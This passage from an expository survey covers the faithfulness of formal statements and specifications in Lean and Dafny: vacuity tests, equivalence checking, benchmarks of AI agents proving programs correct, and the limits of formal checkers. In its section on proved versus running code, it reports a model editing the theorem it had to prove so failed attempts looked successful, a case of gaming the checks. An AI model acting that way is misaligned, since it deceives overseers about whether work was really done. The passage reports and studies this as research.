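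A *vacuity test* checks whether a theorem's proof depends on its conclusion. Mei and Douglas replace the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and see whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the hypotheses are probably contradictory. The test needs a finished proof, and it can miss a vacuous theorem if the proof does not use the contradiction.

They added this test after back-translation approved a vacuous theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function from optics. The source lists the zeros in one quarter of the complex plane by their distance from the origin. The Lean version assumed a list of all of them in order of their real parts. No list can satisfy these hypotheses, because it would have to start with the zero that has the smallest real part. There is no such zero, since some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0. Every other method in the experiment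 accepted the statement.

### Comparison with a reference statement

If a person has already formalized the claim, a program can try to prove that a new version is equivalent. The proof needs strict limits, because any two theorems that Lean can prove are equivalent in the ordinary logical sense that each is true whenever the other is. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker without such limits would accept 1 + 1 = 2 as a version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

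BEq+, which checks whether two formal statements are equivalent, allows only simple automatic steps in the proof. When it accepts two statements as equivalent, it is right 98.0% of the time, but it accepts only 48.3% of the pairs that are equivalent. It can still wrongly accept a pair when both statements are easy to prove, such as n × 1 = n and n + 0 = n, although one is about multiplication and the other about addition.

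It is also unclear how much calculation such a checker should allow. Suppose the reference statement is that the integral of 2x³ ln(x² + 1) from 0 to 1 is positive. Everyone would accept a version with 1 + x² in place of x² + 1. The integral equals 1/4, so 1/4 > 0 is also an equivalent statement. But hardly anyone would call it a translation. Min and colleagues conclude that equivalence between formal statements is partly subjective, because it depends on how much calculation a reader does without noticing.

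Reference formal statements can also be wrong, as can the reference queries in text-to-SQL benchmarks. Min and colleagues cite an audit that corrected 118 of the 371 statements in ProofNet. They also cite at least 58 corrections to the 672 statements in PutnamBench since its release.

People have to find these mistakes by reading, and careful readers can disagree. Mei and Douglas use labels from another audit of ProofNet, which judged 204 of 367 statements incorrect, a much higher share than the 118 corrections imply. Auditors can also be wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* criticises the Lean version of a ProofNet exercise for omitting the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which it calls essential for the result. But the theorem is true in any dimension given the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, so a proof of the more general Lean version would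 also prove the exercise.

### How well the checks work

Mei and Douglas combined a direct judgment by GPT-5.5 with back-translation, numerical sampling and vacuity tests, and flagged a statement if any of these checks found a problem. In October 2026, they published a comparison of this approach with other methods on three sets of labelled statements. The sets are FLMF, which comes from their own project and includes errors they introduced deliberately; Beyond Compilation, which contains graduate-level problems; and ProofNet. LeanScorer, one of the other methods, has a language model assess each component of a statement separately.

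The table gives the share of accepted statements that were wrong:

| Method | FLMF | Beyond Compilation | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 4.8% | 1.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 as sole judge | 15.7% | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as sole judge | 31.0% | 9.2% | 21.4% |
| LeanScorer | 10.8% | 4.0% | 12.6% |

The combined checks achieved this partly by being strict. This is the share of correct statements that each method flagged:

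| Method | FLMF | Beyond Compilation | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 45.1% | 38.4% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 as sole judge | 17.6% | 11.4% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as sole judge | 12.1% | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| LeanScorer | 54.4% | 31.4% | 27.6% |

Strictness is not the whole explanation, because LeanScorer flagged more correct statements on FLMF and ProofNet but still accepted a larger share of wrong ones. The numerical check seems to catch errors that the judges miss. On Beyond Compilation, it flagged 41 statements that the dataset labels correct, and expert review found a real defect in each.

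That review also suggests that the second table overstates the number of false alarms. Among the Beyond Compilation statements that were labeled "correct" but flagged, the experts found 61 defects and 35 false alarms. In 43 of the 61 cases, the defect was in the source, so the Lean version may have been a faithful translation of a faulty problem. On ProofNet, however, they found two defects and 19 false alarms.

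The share of accepted statements that are wrong depends on how many were wrong to begin with, so the first table does not predict the error rate on other work. On FLMF, the combined checks accepted 5 of the 289 wrong statements and 100 of the 182 correct ones. If only one statement in ten had been correct and the checks had performed equally well, about 22% of the accepted statements would have been wrong. Mei and Douglas also developed their method on the FLMF project, so the results on the other two sets are better evidence of how it would do elsewhere. Those sets have no finished proofs, so the placeholder test could not run on them.

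### A verified theorem and an unverified paper

Sometimes the intended claim is that a written proof is correct, which a Lean proof of the same theorem does not establish. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean's acceptance therefore showed that the theorem was true, but not that the written proof was right.

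They found larger differences between OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem and its Lean formalization. A lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, which makes it weaker, though evidently strong enough for the rest of the Lean proof. Another bound has a different form in Lean and a substantially different proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* comments that anyone can check a Lean proof by machine, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. This is true of the final theorem if its formal statement is faithful, but not necessarily of the paper's intermediate results.

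Bastounis and colleagues argue that an AI system can produce such a mismatch whenever its only objective is a Lean proof that compiles. If a step in the paper fails, replacing it with one that works serves that objective. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. A mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger lemma therefore still needs either someone to check its written proof or a separate Lean proof of it. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not help by itself, because somebody would then have to compare the translation with both the Lean code and the paper.

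### Why no formal check can settle faithfulness

To check by fixed rules that a Lean statement captures what someone means, a program needs a formal description of that meaning. The program may then prove that the description and the statement are equivalent. But someone still has to establish that the description captures the intended meaning, and adding another description would raise the same problem.

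A reference statement must itself be checked against the intended claim, so comparing a formal statement with it doesn't remove the problem. A language model can compare a Lean statement directly with ordinary prose, but its verdict is a judgment, not a formal check. Numerical and vacuity tests follow fixed rules, but they test whether a statement is true or trivial, so a true and nontrivial statement can pass them without expressing the intended claim.

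Bastounis and colleagues make the stronger claim that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no algorithm can solve. They argue that whether a text describes a well-defined object can depend on the answer to a very hard computational question, so no algorithm can work on every text. Like Rice's theorem, this does not establish how hard a particular case is, and most people can easily read the claim about the sets M and N.

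In practice, the regress ends when a person reads the formal statement and compares it with what they meant. This is feasible because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, whose Lean proof is 13 million lines long.

The person may also be able to ask whoever posed the problem. OpenAI says its Navier–Stokes result establishes statements C and D of the official prize problem. Charles Fefferman, who wrote that official description, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled the problem was solved. This is good evidence that the result is the kind he had in mind, though it doesn't show that he inspected the Lean statement. Nobody could get such evidence from Erdős, because he is dead.

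Reading the statement is much less reassuring when it depends on many new definitions. Buzzard gives the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which says that two numbers attached to an elliptic curve are always equal. The final line of a Lean version could be very short. But when problem 124 was being discussed, Mathlib defined elliptic curves but neither number. Someone would have had to write both definitions and any others they depend on, and a mistake in any of them could change what the final line means without changing its text.

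Min and colleagues show that this can happen with school geometry too. In one formal system, a statement of Pythagoras's theorem depends on definitions of angles and triangles, which depend on basic notions such as points and being on the same side of a line. The best method they cite translated 71.4% of the theorem statements in this system correctly, after people had written all the definitions. A reader who starts without those definitions has to check every layer of them as well as the theorem statement.

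People can test a definition as well as read it. Someone who has defined prime numbers can check the definition by proving in Lean that 7 is prime and 9 is not. Mei and Douglas define each mathematical function only once, so every numerical test of an equation that uses the function also tests its definition. Mathlib's definitions get similar testing, because a wrong one would probably have broken some of the many theorems that depend on it. A definition that an AI system has just written for a single project has had no such testing.

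In the forum thread with Breitner and Hanson, Jason Rute proposed that mathematicians agree on a "challenge file" for each open problem, containing the formal statement with the proof left blank. Many people could then check the same statement before a prover starts work on it. As Rute warns, an agreed statement may still be wrong, but a correction would apply to every later attempt.

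## Programs proved to meet a specification

A program specification is also a formal statement, and it can be unfaithful in the same ways as a theorem statement. Proving that a program sorts lists requires a definition of sorting, and it is easy to leave out half of that definition.

### A specification for sorting

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers write the specification next to the code, as in this first attempt for a method that takes a list `a` and returns a list `b`:

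```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
```

The `ensures` line is a *postcondition*, a condition that must hold when the method finishes. It requires the output to be in order, with no item larger than a later one. A method that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no items out of order.

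Another postcondition rules that method out:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how many times each value occurs but not the order, so `b` must now be a rearrangement of `a`. If the specification required only that the two lists have the same length and contain the same distinct values, a method could turn [1, 2, 2] into [1, 1, 2].

For whole numbers, these postconditions allow only one output. If the method sorted a shop's orders by date instead, either of two orders from the same day could come first, which might matter to the shop. The postconditions also don't limit running time or memory use. A method that tries every arrangement of the list until it finds a sorted one would satisfy them, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements.

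A *precondition* is a condition that must hold when a method starts. Binary search works only on a sorted list, so its precondition is that the list is sorted. Dafny assumes this while it checks the search, and checks that every call supplies a sorted list. If code outside Dafny calls the search, nothing checks the precondition.

A method with a loop usually also needs an *invariant*, a condition that holds before and after every pass through the loop. Insertion sort, for example, takes the items one at a time and moves each to its place among the items before it. A suitable invariant is that the first k items are in order and the whole list is a rearrangement of the input, where k is the number of items handled so far. The verifier checks that:

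1. The invariant holds at the start. When k is 0, there are no items to be out of order, and the list is still the input.
2. If the invariant holds before a pass, it also holds after that pass.
3. The invariant implies the postconditions at the end, when k is the length of the list.
4. The loop does end.

Users don't have to trust whoever wrote the invariant, because the verifier checks it too. A bad invariant can make the verifier reject a correct program, but it can't make the verifier accept one that violates its specification. A person still has to judge whether the preconditions and postconditions describe the right behaviour.

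### Automatic solvers and explicit proofs

To check a method, Dafny produces logical formulas that together imply that the code meets its specification, and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. Verus does much the same for Rust programs. If Z3 proves every formula, nobody has to write a proof. If Z3 fails to prove one, the programmer adds hints, such as a stronger invariant or an intermediate fact for Z3 to prove first. Verification therefore depends heavily on what Z3 can prove, as *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) points out.

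*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by an engineer at the formal-methods company Galois, describes the choice between solvers and Lean as a trade-off between automation and generality. Solvers work in a simple logical language, which makes them predictable enough that Amazon runs one a billion times a day to check who can access its customers' stored files. Lean can express far more mathematics, but a person or a model has to find the proofs.

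In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of tool to verify repairs to real software. They note that solvers are faster but offer no recourse when they time out. Dafny's trusted base is also larger than Lean's, since it includes Z3 and the program that produces the formulas.

### Verified programs without a postcondition

A verifier can accept nearly every program if the specifications require almost nothing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny. On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as termination but nothing about the results they return. On a harder benchmark, about 89% of the accepted programs had no postcondition.

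The example prompt in the earlier paper had no postcondition either, so the model was following its instructions. The 99.1% figure is not the share of programs that are correct.

Some postconditions are too weak. Vempaty and colleagues describe a method that should return the largest number in a list, but whose postcondition requires only that the result is not negative. Dafny accepts the method even though it returns 0 for [5, 3, 7].

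Their own system requires every program to refer to a separately written specification. Even so, 11.5% of the programs it verified for one Rust benchmark failed hidden tests, as did 14.8% for another, VeriContest. If the tests and tools were right, the specifications must have allowed wrong results.

One remedy is to test the specification. VeriContest turns each postcondition into a program and runs it on outputs known to be wrong. If the postcondition accepts one of them, it is too weak. The output 0 for [5, 3, 7] would expose the faulty postcondition for the largest number.

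### How well models prove programs correct

If people supply a sound specification, current agents can usually write the proof for a small program. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) tested a repair loop on DafnyBench, a set of programs with the invariants and other hints removed. The loop restored enough hints for Dafny to accept 92.7% of the programs, 6.5 percentage points more than the best earlier system.

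Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested agents on two Lean benchmarks in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. VERINA is a set of 189 small tasks, for which the agents received the reference programs and specifications and had to prove that each program met its specification. CLEVER adapts 161 problems from HumanEval, for which the agents had to write both the program and the proof.

Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) converts 43 real software projects into Lean, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. For example, one specification for a bank ledger requires a new account to have a balance of zero. An agent solves a project only if it writes all the functions and proves all the specifications.

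| Benchmark | What the system receives | What it has to write | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Program and specification | Invariants and other hints | 725 of 782 |
| VERINA | Program and specification | Proof | 159 of the 183 tasks without known errors |
| CLEVER | Specification | Program and proof | 72 of the 78 tasks without known errors |
| Vero | Specifications for a whole project | Programs and proofs | 27 of 43 projects |

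Ten of the Vero projects were too hard for every system, with or without working programs to start from. The agents tended to work on each specification separately, but the hard projects needed a shared collection of lemmas.

The agents sometimes made a proof easier by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specification. The rules allow this, but it would be a loss if the original algorithm was complicated because it had to be fast.

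Vero also lets an agent prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that a reference program is wrong. While the benchmark was being built, such proofs revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

### When the model also writes the specification

The full CLEVER task starts from a description in English and has four steps:

1. The agent writes a formal specification from the description.
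2. It tries to prove that this specification is equivalent to a reference specification written by a person.
3. It writes a program.
4. It proves that the program meets the reference specification.

When CLEVER was new, the best systems completed all four steps for one problem out of 161, with a time limit of ten minutes. Sosso and colleagues gave agents better tools and up to an hour or more per step. Their strongest agent was Claude Code with Opus 4.6, which achieved the following over several runs:

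| Result for Claude Code | Problems out of 161 |
|---|---|
| Wrote an arguably valid specification | 159 (98.8%) |
| Proved its specification equivalent to the reference | 67 (41.6%) |
| Proved a program correct against the reference | 104 (64.6%) |
| Proved a program correct against its own specification | 154 (95.7%) |

The 98.8% figure should be treated with some caution. A specification counted as valid if the agent attempting the equivalence proof judged it a reasonable reading of the description. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work but did not have outsiders judge each specification. The figure also combines three kinds of prompt, and the simplest prompt alone gave 91.3%. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so the models had probably seen its problems in training.

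CLEVER's creators reviewed the faults that Sosso and colleagues reported in the benchmark and accepted all of them. The reference specification was wrong in 80 of the 161 problems. In 21 problems, it reflected a misreading of the description, and in 15 it used "and" where the condition needed "if … then". For example, a specification might need to require that if a list has any items, the result is the largest. With "and", it requires that the list has items and the result is the largest, which no program can satisfy for an empty list.

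Claude's specification can also differ from the reference when both are correct. For 13 problems, the English description had more than one defensible reading, and none of Claude's specifications matched the reference. Many such differences concerned unusual inputs. For example, a description that asks for the largest item might not cover the empty list, so one specification could require a result of 0 and another could allow any result. Asking Claude for every reasonable reading hardly helped. It produced 290 candidates for 105 problems, and only 15 of them were equivalent to the reference.

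Equivalence proofs can be vacuous too. CLEVER's theorem is that a program meets one specification exactly when it meets the other. If no program can meet either, the theorem is true even if the two specifications require different things. Claude proved two such equivalences.

Sosso and colleagues therefore doubt that equivalence with a single reference measures how well a model writes specifications. They recommend clarifying each description until it has only one reading and requiring a proved program for each specification, which would exclude the vacuous cases. Where equivalence is too hard to prove, they suggest combining tests of the specification with judgments by language models.

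The results also show that a correctness proof reveals little about faults in the specification. Claude proved a program correct for 34 of the 81 problems with a faulty reference or supporting definition. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 problems where the fault weakened the specification, compared with 21 of the other 64. A weaker specification is easier to satisfy, so a proof attempt is least likely to expose the faults that are most likely to let a checker accept an incorrect program.

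*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing Python code instead of an English description. Its 884 tasks range from introductory exercises to cryptography and medical devices. The agent has to write a Lean version of each program, state theorems about it and prove them. The main scores come from 176 reference files that cover part of the benchmark.

Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 wrote a file that Lean accepted for every task they completed. But Lean accepts files that use `sorry` in place of a proof, and on average Codex had proved only 24% of the theorems it stated and Claude Code only 11%. A language model rated from 0 to 1 how well these theorems matched the reference theorems, and both agents averaged about 0.1.

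Miranda and colleagues conclude that stating the right theorems is at least as hard for agents as proving them. The doubts about CLEVER apply here too, because an agent may have chosen different but equally sensible theorems. The reference files themselves prove only about 57% of their theorems. VeriBench is therefore better evidence that agents leave proofs unfinished than that they state the wrong theorems. Newer models have since replaced both models these agents used.

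### Proofs compared with tests on real bugs

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should require proofs because tests can't distinguish correct code from code that merely passes them. To show that this matters outside small exercises, they took six bugs from SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects. In each case, their Lean specification rejected the faulty code, which had passed the project's own tests, and accepted the repaired version.

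One bug concerned derangements, which are rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the input instead of the input itself. For the input [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0] as a derangement, because neither item is in the same place as in the sorted copy, [0, 1]. The mistake had no effect on inputs that were already sorted.

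The specification requires every item in an accepted candidate to differ from the item in the same place in the input. A function that rejects every candidate would also satisfy it, much as the empty list satisfied the first specification for sorting. Amrollahi and colleagues left this gap deliberately because they wanted each specification to target one bug.

They wrote these specifications after the bugs were known, and they selected the six from about twenty attempts. A single test with the input [1, 0] would also have caught this bug. The specification's advantage is that its author only needs to know what a derangement is, while a tester has to think of trying an unsorted list.

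Amrollahi and colleagues also cite programs that pass their tests but have no proof. On VeriBench, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 59 such programs for 153 tasks and proved only one program correct. Together with the 113 unproved programs on VERINA, this suggests a large gap between writing code and proving it correct. But the model never proved that a program which passed its tests was wrong, and Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the unproved programs are probably correct.

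The gap also depends on how the model searches for proofs. The agents that Sosso and colleagues tested on VERINA used an older model, Opus 4.5, but did far better than Amrollahi and colleagues' model. The agents could search Lean's library and inspect unfinished goals, while the other model received only error messages between short attempts. These better tools probably explain much of the difference, although the agents also had a somewhat different task, since they proved reference programs instead of their own.

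In a larger comparison, Ma and colleagues wrote formal specifications for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. In one problem, a charting library cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each side of the box to touch a point. Without the second requirement, an enormous box would pass.

Ma and colleagues tested each specification by checking that it rejected the original faulty code and most small alterations of the correct code. They also used language models to look for wrong programs that the specification would accept. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 repair the 500 problems. About a quarter of the repairs that passed all the hidden tests still gave wrong results on some input, judged by these specifications.

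Giving the agent the correct specification raised the share of problems it solved from 85.0% to 95.1%. The agent did no better when it wrote its own specification and verified its repair against that. The supplied specifications were written with access to the correct repair and the hidden tests, and they included details that the bug report left vague, so some of the gain probably came from a clearer request rather than from the proof.

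Ma and colleagues report that 56% of the agent's own specifications passed their audit. This conflicts with the failure rates they report, 51% for solved problems and 92% for unsolved ones, which would put the overall pass rate below half. By either count, many of the specifications were faulty, usually because they covered only part of the required behaviour.

### From the proved code to the running program

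Even a proof against the right specification covers only the code it is about. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in April 2026 to break the compression library that Claude wrote in Lean, which had a proof that decompression restores the original data.

The investigator removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent would not know that the code came with proofs. The agent then ran the program more than 105 million times on automatically altered inputs, with tools that detect crashes and memory errors. It found no memory errors in the proved code, but it did find two faults elsewhere:

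- The part that reads archive files could crash on a malformed file. Nobody had written a specification for this part.
- Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses, had a memory error. The proofs assume that the runtime works correctly.

The proofs did not cover the archive reader, which was part of the program in use. The runtime fault violated a condition that the proofs assumed. The third premise therefore failed in both possible ways, although every proof remained valid. A fix for the runtime was awaiting approval when the investigator published the results.

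The absence of errors in the proved code is encouraging, but the proofs are not the only reason for it. Lean's type system also prevents most memory errors in ordinary Lean programs, and the tools were not mainly checking whether data came back changed. In 2011, random testing of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, similarly found bugs in the parts without a proof and none in the verified optimisations.

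The round-trip theorem also does not guarantee that other programs can read the compressed files, since a private format would satisfy it too. The library's test suite helps check this. The Lean project (2026) gives a newer version of the theorem in its June slides. It replaces the fixed limit of one gibibyte with a maximum output size, set by the caller, that is at least as large as the original data.

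The proved code and the running code can differ even more when they are in different languages. Ma and colleagues verify a model of each repair in a language such as Lean, but the project runs a Python version, and no formal proof connects the two. The researchers compare the two versions on at least 100,000 generated inputs and have language models look for differences. For Lean models, the comparison runs an agent-written Python translation of the model, which they call the weakest link in the guarantee. VeriBench has the same limitation, because a proof about the Lean version does not certify the original Python.

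Automatic translation reduces this problem, but the translator must then be trusted too. In Vempaty and colleagues' experiment, 209 of the 9,731 programs that Dafny accepted on one benchmark failed to compile into Python. Those failures were visible, but a translation that changed a program's behaviour might go unnoticed.

A generator can also exploit the difference. Lean can run hand-optimized code in place of a function's definition, so an agent could prove a theorem about one function and run another. Vero's grader checks for this. In early runs on CLEVER, the model Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, including the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits made failed attempts look successful until Sosso and colleagues added a program that restored the original text.

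### Which software is worth specifying

Proofs are most useful when the specification is much shorter than the program and changes less often:

| Software | A possible specification | How stable it is |
|---|---|---|
| File formats and parsers | Writing data and reading it back returns the original | Stable once people have agreed on the format |
| Cryptography | The fast program computes the same function as a simple reference version | Stable while the standard remains in use |
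| Access rules | Nobody outside the company can read these files | The rules change, but a solver can recheck them |
| Business logic | The price follows this month's discounts and exceptions | Changes often, with many special cases |
| User interfaces | A new customer can find the right button | No formal statement captures this well |

For software in the first three rows, a mistake can also be expensive, and attackers may search for the one input that triggers it. Business logic is harder because each policy change may require a new specification, code and proofs. Writing the rules formally can still help. The shop with contradictory shipping rules, for example, would have had to choose between them once it had a proof that no program could satisfy them all.

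The case for adopting proofs widely is that they are becoming much easier to produce while bugs are becoming easier to find. Experts used to spend years on the proofs for a single system. When the Galois engineer used Claude Code to formalize an old research paper in 2025, the agent could do much of the work, but its rare conceptual mistakes took so long to fix that doing it by hand would probably have been quicker. Agents can now prove most small programs correct and have formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. The same progress helps attackers search ordinary software for bugs. Amrollahi and colleagues add that people can write a specification once and use it to check code from every later model. The Lean files for their six bugs had a median length of only 28 lines.

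The argument against wide adoption is that finding the proof was only part of the work. Only about half of the 2,535 lines in the Galois project were proof, and someone still has to check whether the definitions mean what they should. Specifications that agents wrote for themselves did not help them repair real software, so wide adoption would bring little benefit unless people wrote or reviewed the specifications. A careless specification may do harm if users take "verified" to mean "correct". Tests take less work, can run on the finished program in its real environment, and don't require anyone who can read Lean or Dafny.

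On present evidence, the objections are convincing for whole applications but much less so for their stable parts. A shop could prove that transfers between accounts never create or destroy money, and rely on tests for its discounts and web pages. The compression library shows that choosing these parts needs care. Its archive reader was a good candidate for a specification because it handled files from strangers in a fixed format, but its developers had not written one.

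## Tasks that have no formal checker

A program can check that a transfer between accounts creates no money, because the amounts are numbers and the rule is simple arithmetic. People also ask language models for summaries, legal opinions, diagnoses and actions on their behalf, and no compiler or proof assistant can accept or reject most of these. A formal checker can decide whether an output is good only if three conditions hold:

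1. Someone can write the output in a formal language without losing what matters in it.
2. Someone can state the intended property in a formal language.
3. The checker has the facts on which that property depends.

A proof about whole numbers meets all three. The proof and the statement are both formal, and whether the proof is valid depends only on them and on Lean's rules. Other tasks usually meet some of the conditions:

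| Task | What a program can check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a news article | Every name and number in the summary also appears in the article | A formal output |
| Advise whether a landlord took reasonable care | The cited cases exist, and the deadlines are right | A formal property |
| Diagnose a patient | The disease code exists and does not conflict with the recorded test results | The facts |
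| Delete an old folder for a user | The agent has permission to delete it | A formal property and the facts |

A program that checks a summary against an article has the full text, so it has all the article's facts. But if the article reports that a minister denied resigning, the summary "The minister resigned" passes a check on names and numbers. To catch the mistake by fixed rules, someone would first have to translate both texts into logic, and the check would depend on that translation. Whether the summary keeps the important points also depends on who will read it and why.

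The conclusion of a legal opinion can be formal, such as whether a landlord is liable. It is hard to check when it depends on what is "reasonable", because courts apply that word case by case. Where the law gives a formula, as for many taxes, a program can check the calculation.

A diagnosis can be output as a code from a standard list, and the intended property is that the patient has that disease. However, a checking program has only the patient's record, and a disease can be present without leaving any trace there.

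When an agent issues a single formal command to delete a folder, a check that it has permission to do so can be sound. But whether the deletion does harm depends on what counts as harm and whether anyone still needs the files, and perhaps nobody has written those things down.

### A medication order

Suppose a hospital lets a language model draft medication orders, and a program checks each draft before a nurse acts on it. For a six-year-old with a fever, the model drafts an order for 600 mg of paracetamol by mouth. The rules here are simplified for illustration:

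| Check | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drug code | The drug is on the hospital's list | Passes |
| Unit | The dose is in milligrams | Passes |
| Dose range | At most 15 mg per kilogram of recorded weight | Passes, since 15 × 44 = 660 |
| Interactions | No listed conflict with the patient's recorded drugs | Passes |

The program would always reject an invented drug or a dose of 600 grams, however convincing the model's explanation. But this child weighs 20 kg, and the record lists 44 kg because someone typed the scale's reading in pounds into the field for kilograms. The program applied its rule correctly to the wrong weight and accepted an order for 600 mg, twice the correct limit of 300 mg.

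The hospital could add a rule that flags 44 kg as unusual for a six-year-old. It would catch this mistake, but it would also flag a child who really weighs that much and miss smaller errors. No such rule helps with facts missing from the record. If the parents have given the child a cold remedy containing paracetamol and told nobody, the program can't add up the two doses.

The program also cannot establish that the child needs the drug, because someone has to examine the child to determine that. The hospital could require a reason on every order and reject drugs not approved for that reason. The model would then write "fever", and the order would pass whether or not the child had one. A model trained on the program's verdicts might learn which reasons pass.

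### Reasoning steps translated into Lean

Where the output is prose, a language model can translate it into a formal language before the check. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, did this for solutions to mathematics problems:

1. A model writes five solutions to a problem in ordinary language, and a model splits each one into steps.
2. GPT-4o translates each step into a Lean theorem. Its hypotheses come from the problem and the earlier steps, and its conclusion is what the new step claims.
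3. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model trained to write Lean proofs, makes up to 16 attempts to prove the theorem.

Each step receives one of four verdicts: it needs no check, the translation failed, Lean accepted a proof, or the translation succeeded but the prover found no proof. GPT-4o itself classifies steps as too simple to need a check.

Since a missing proof may only mean that the translation is faulty or the prover too weak, Liu and colleagues don't reject solutions with unproved steps. A small neural network turns each solution's sequence of verdicts into a score, and the system combines this with the score from a *process reward model*, a model trained to judge reasoning steps. It then picks the solution with the highest combined score. These are the shares of correct answers on MATH-500:

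| How the system chose an answer | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 49.1% | 76.9% |
| Majority vote of five | 50.5% | 78.9% |
| Lean verdicts alone | 55.1% | 78.9% |
| Best reward model alone | 58.1% | 79.8% |
| Lean verdicts and a reward model | 60.0% | 80.4% |
| A perfect choice among the five | 70.8% | 87.8% |

The Lean verdicts alone did worse than the best learned judge, but adding them to a judge helped a little. For GPT-4o, the combination solved about three more problems out of 500 than the best judge did. Liu and colleagues estimate that checking a step this way takes four to eight times as many model calls as using a reward model.

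The study also examined 43,652 steps from solutions by Llama 3.1. GPT-4o translated 30,809 of them into valid Lean, and the prover proved 25,017 of those. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps that the prover failed to prove. A formal proof of a step was therefore only a weak signal that the final answer was right. Part of the explanation is harmless, since a valid step can belong to a solution that goes wrong elsewhere. But GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, also rated 18.6% of the translations as poor matches for the original step.

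One of their examples shows how a mistake can enter through the translation into Lean. A shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the solution gives the original price as $36. The Lean theorem assumes that the sale price is 0.4 times the original and proves that the original price is $36. The translating model derived 0.4 from "60% off". If the solution and the translation had both misread this as "60% of the original price", the theorem would have assumed 0.6, and Lean would have accepted a proof that the original price was $24.

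The models in these experiments date from 2024. Current provers would leave fewer true steps unproved, and current translators would no doubt make fewer mistakes, but Lean still could not check whether 0.6 is a correct translation of the words "60% off".

### Claims about a table

Lean knows nothing about prices or populations, so a system that checks factual claims needs a source of facts. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, describes EG-VAR, which takes its facts from a table and does not let the language model supply any:

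1. The model translates a question into a Lean goal with a blank for the answer.
2. It requests entries or totals from the table. An ordinary program looks them up and adds the results to the Lean file as axioms.
3. Rules that a curator has prepared for the table, called *lifts*, connect its entries with claims about the world. A lift might connect the word "alabama" in the row with the highest rate to the claim that Alabama has the highest rate of HIV infection.
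4. The model proposes an answer and a proof. If Lean's kernel accepts the proof, the system labels the answer "verified". If no attempt succeeds, it gives no answer.

The model can't add its own axioms, so every verified answer depends on a lookup the system has recorded. Anyone can recheck the proof later without running the model again.

EG-VAR answered all 120 questions in its main test correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 114 correctly with the same lookup tools but no Lean, and 107 with only the table. However, this test used Lean goals prepared in advance, and the automated process that prepared them had also selected the questions for being unambiguous. It therefore left out the translation. Ren then had the models translate the same 120 questions themselves:

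| Outcome | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| The question was ambiguous | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The benchmark's answer was wrong | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| The model mistranslated the question | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| No answer | 6.7% | 5.0% |

The mistranslation rates represent four questions for one model and two for the other, too few to compare the models. With Sonnet, the complete system also answered a smaller share of questions correctly than Sonnet did with the tools alone (95%). The complete system added a record of the evidence for each verified answer and the option of giving no answer when the proof failed.

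Another test shows what that record is worth. Ren changed entries in real tables so that they contradicted what the models had learned in training. One table gave Mont Blanc a height of 4,500 metres, which made it lower than Monte Rosa at 4,634. With prepared goals, EG-VAR followed the table in all 40 comparisons. Sonnet with the tools alone followed it in 34 and otherwise gave the answer it remembered. (The weaker Claude Haiku followed the table in all 40 with the tools alone, so not every model needs Lean for this.)

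Mont Blanc is the higher mountain, so EG-VAR's verified answers in this test matched the tables but were wrong. A company asking about its own sales records would want answers that match its tables, but in the hospital the same behaviour would reproduce the error about the child's weight. Ren excludes corrupted data, mistranslated questions and faulty lifts from the guarantee.

### Answers compared with a company's rules

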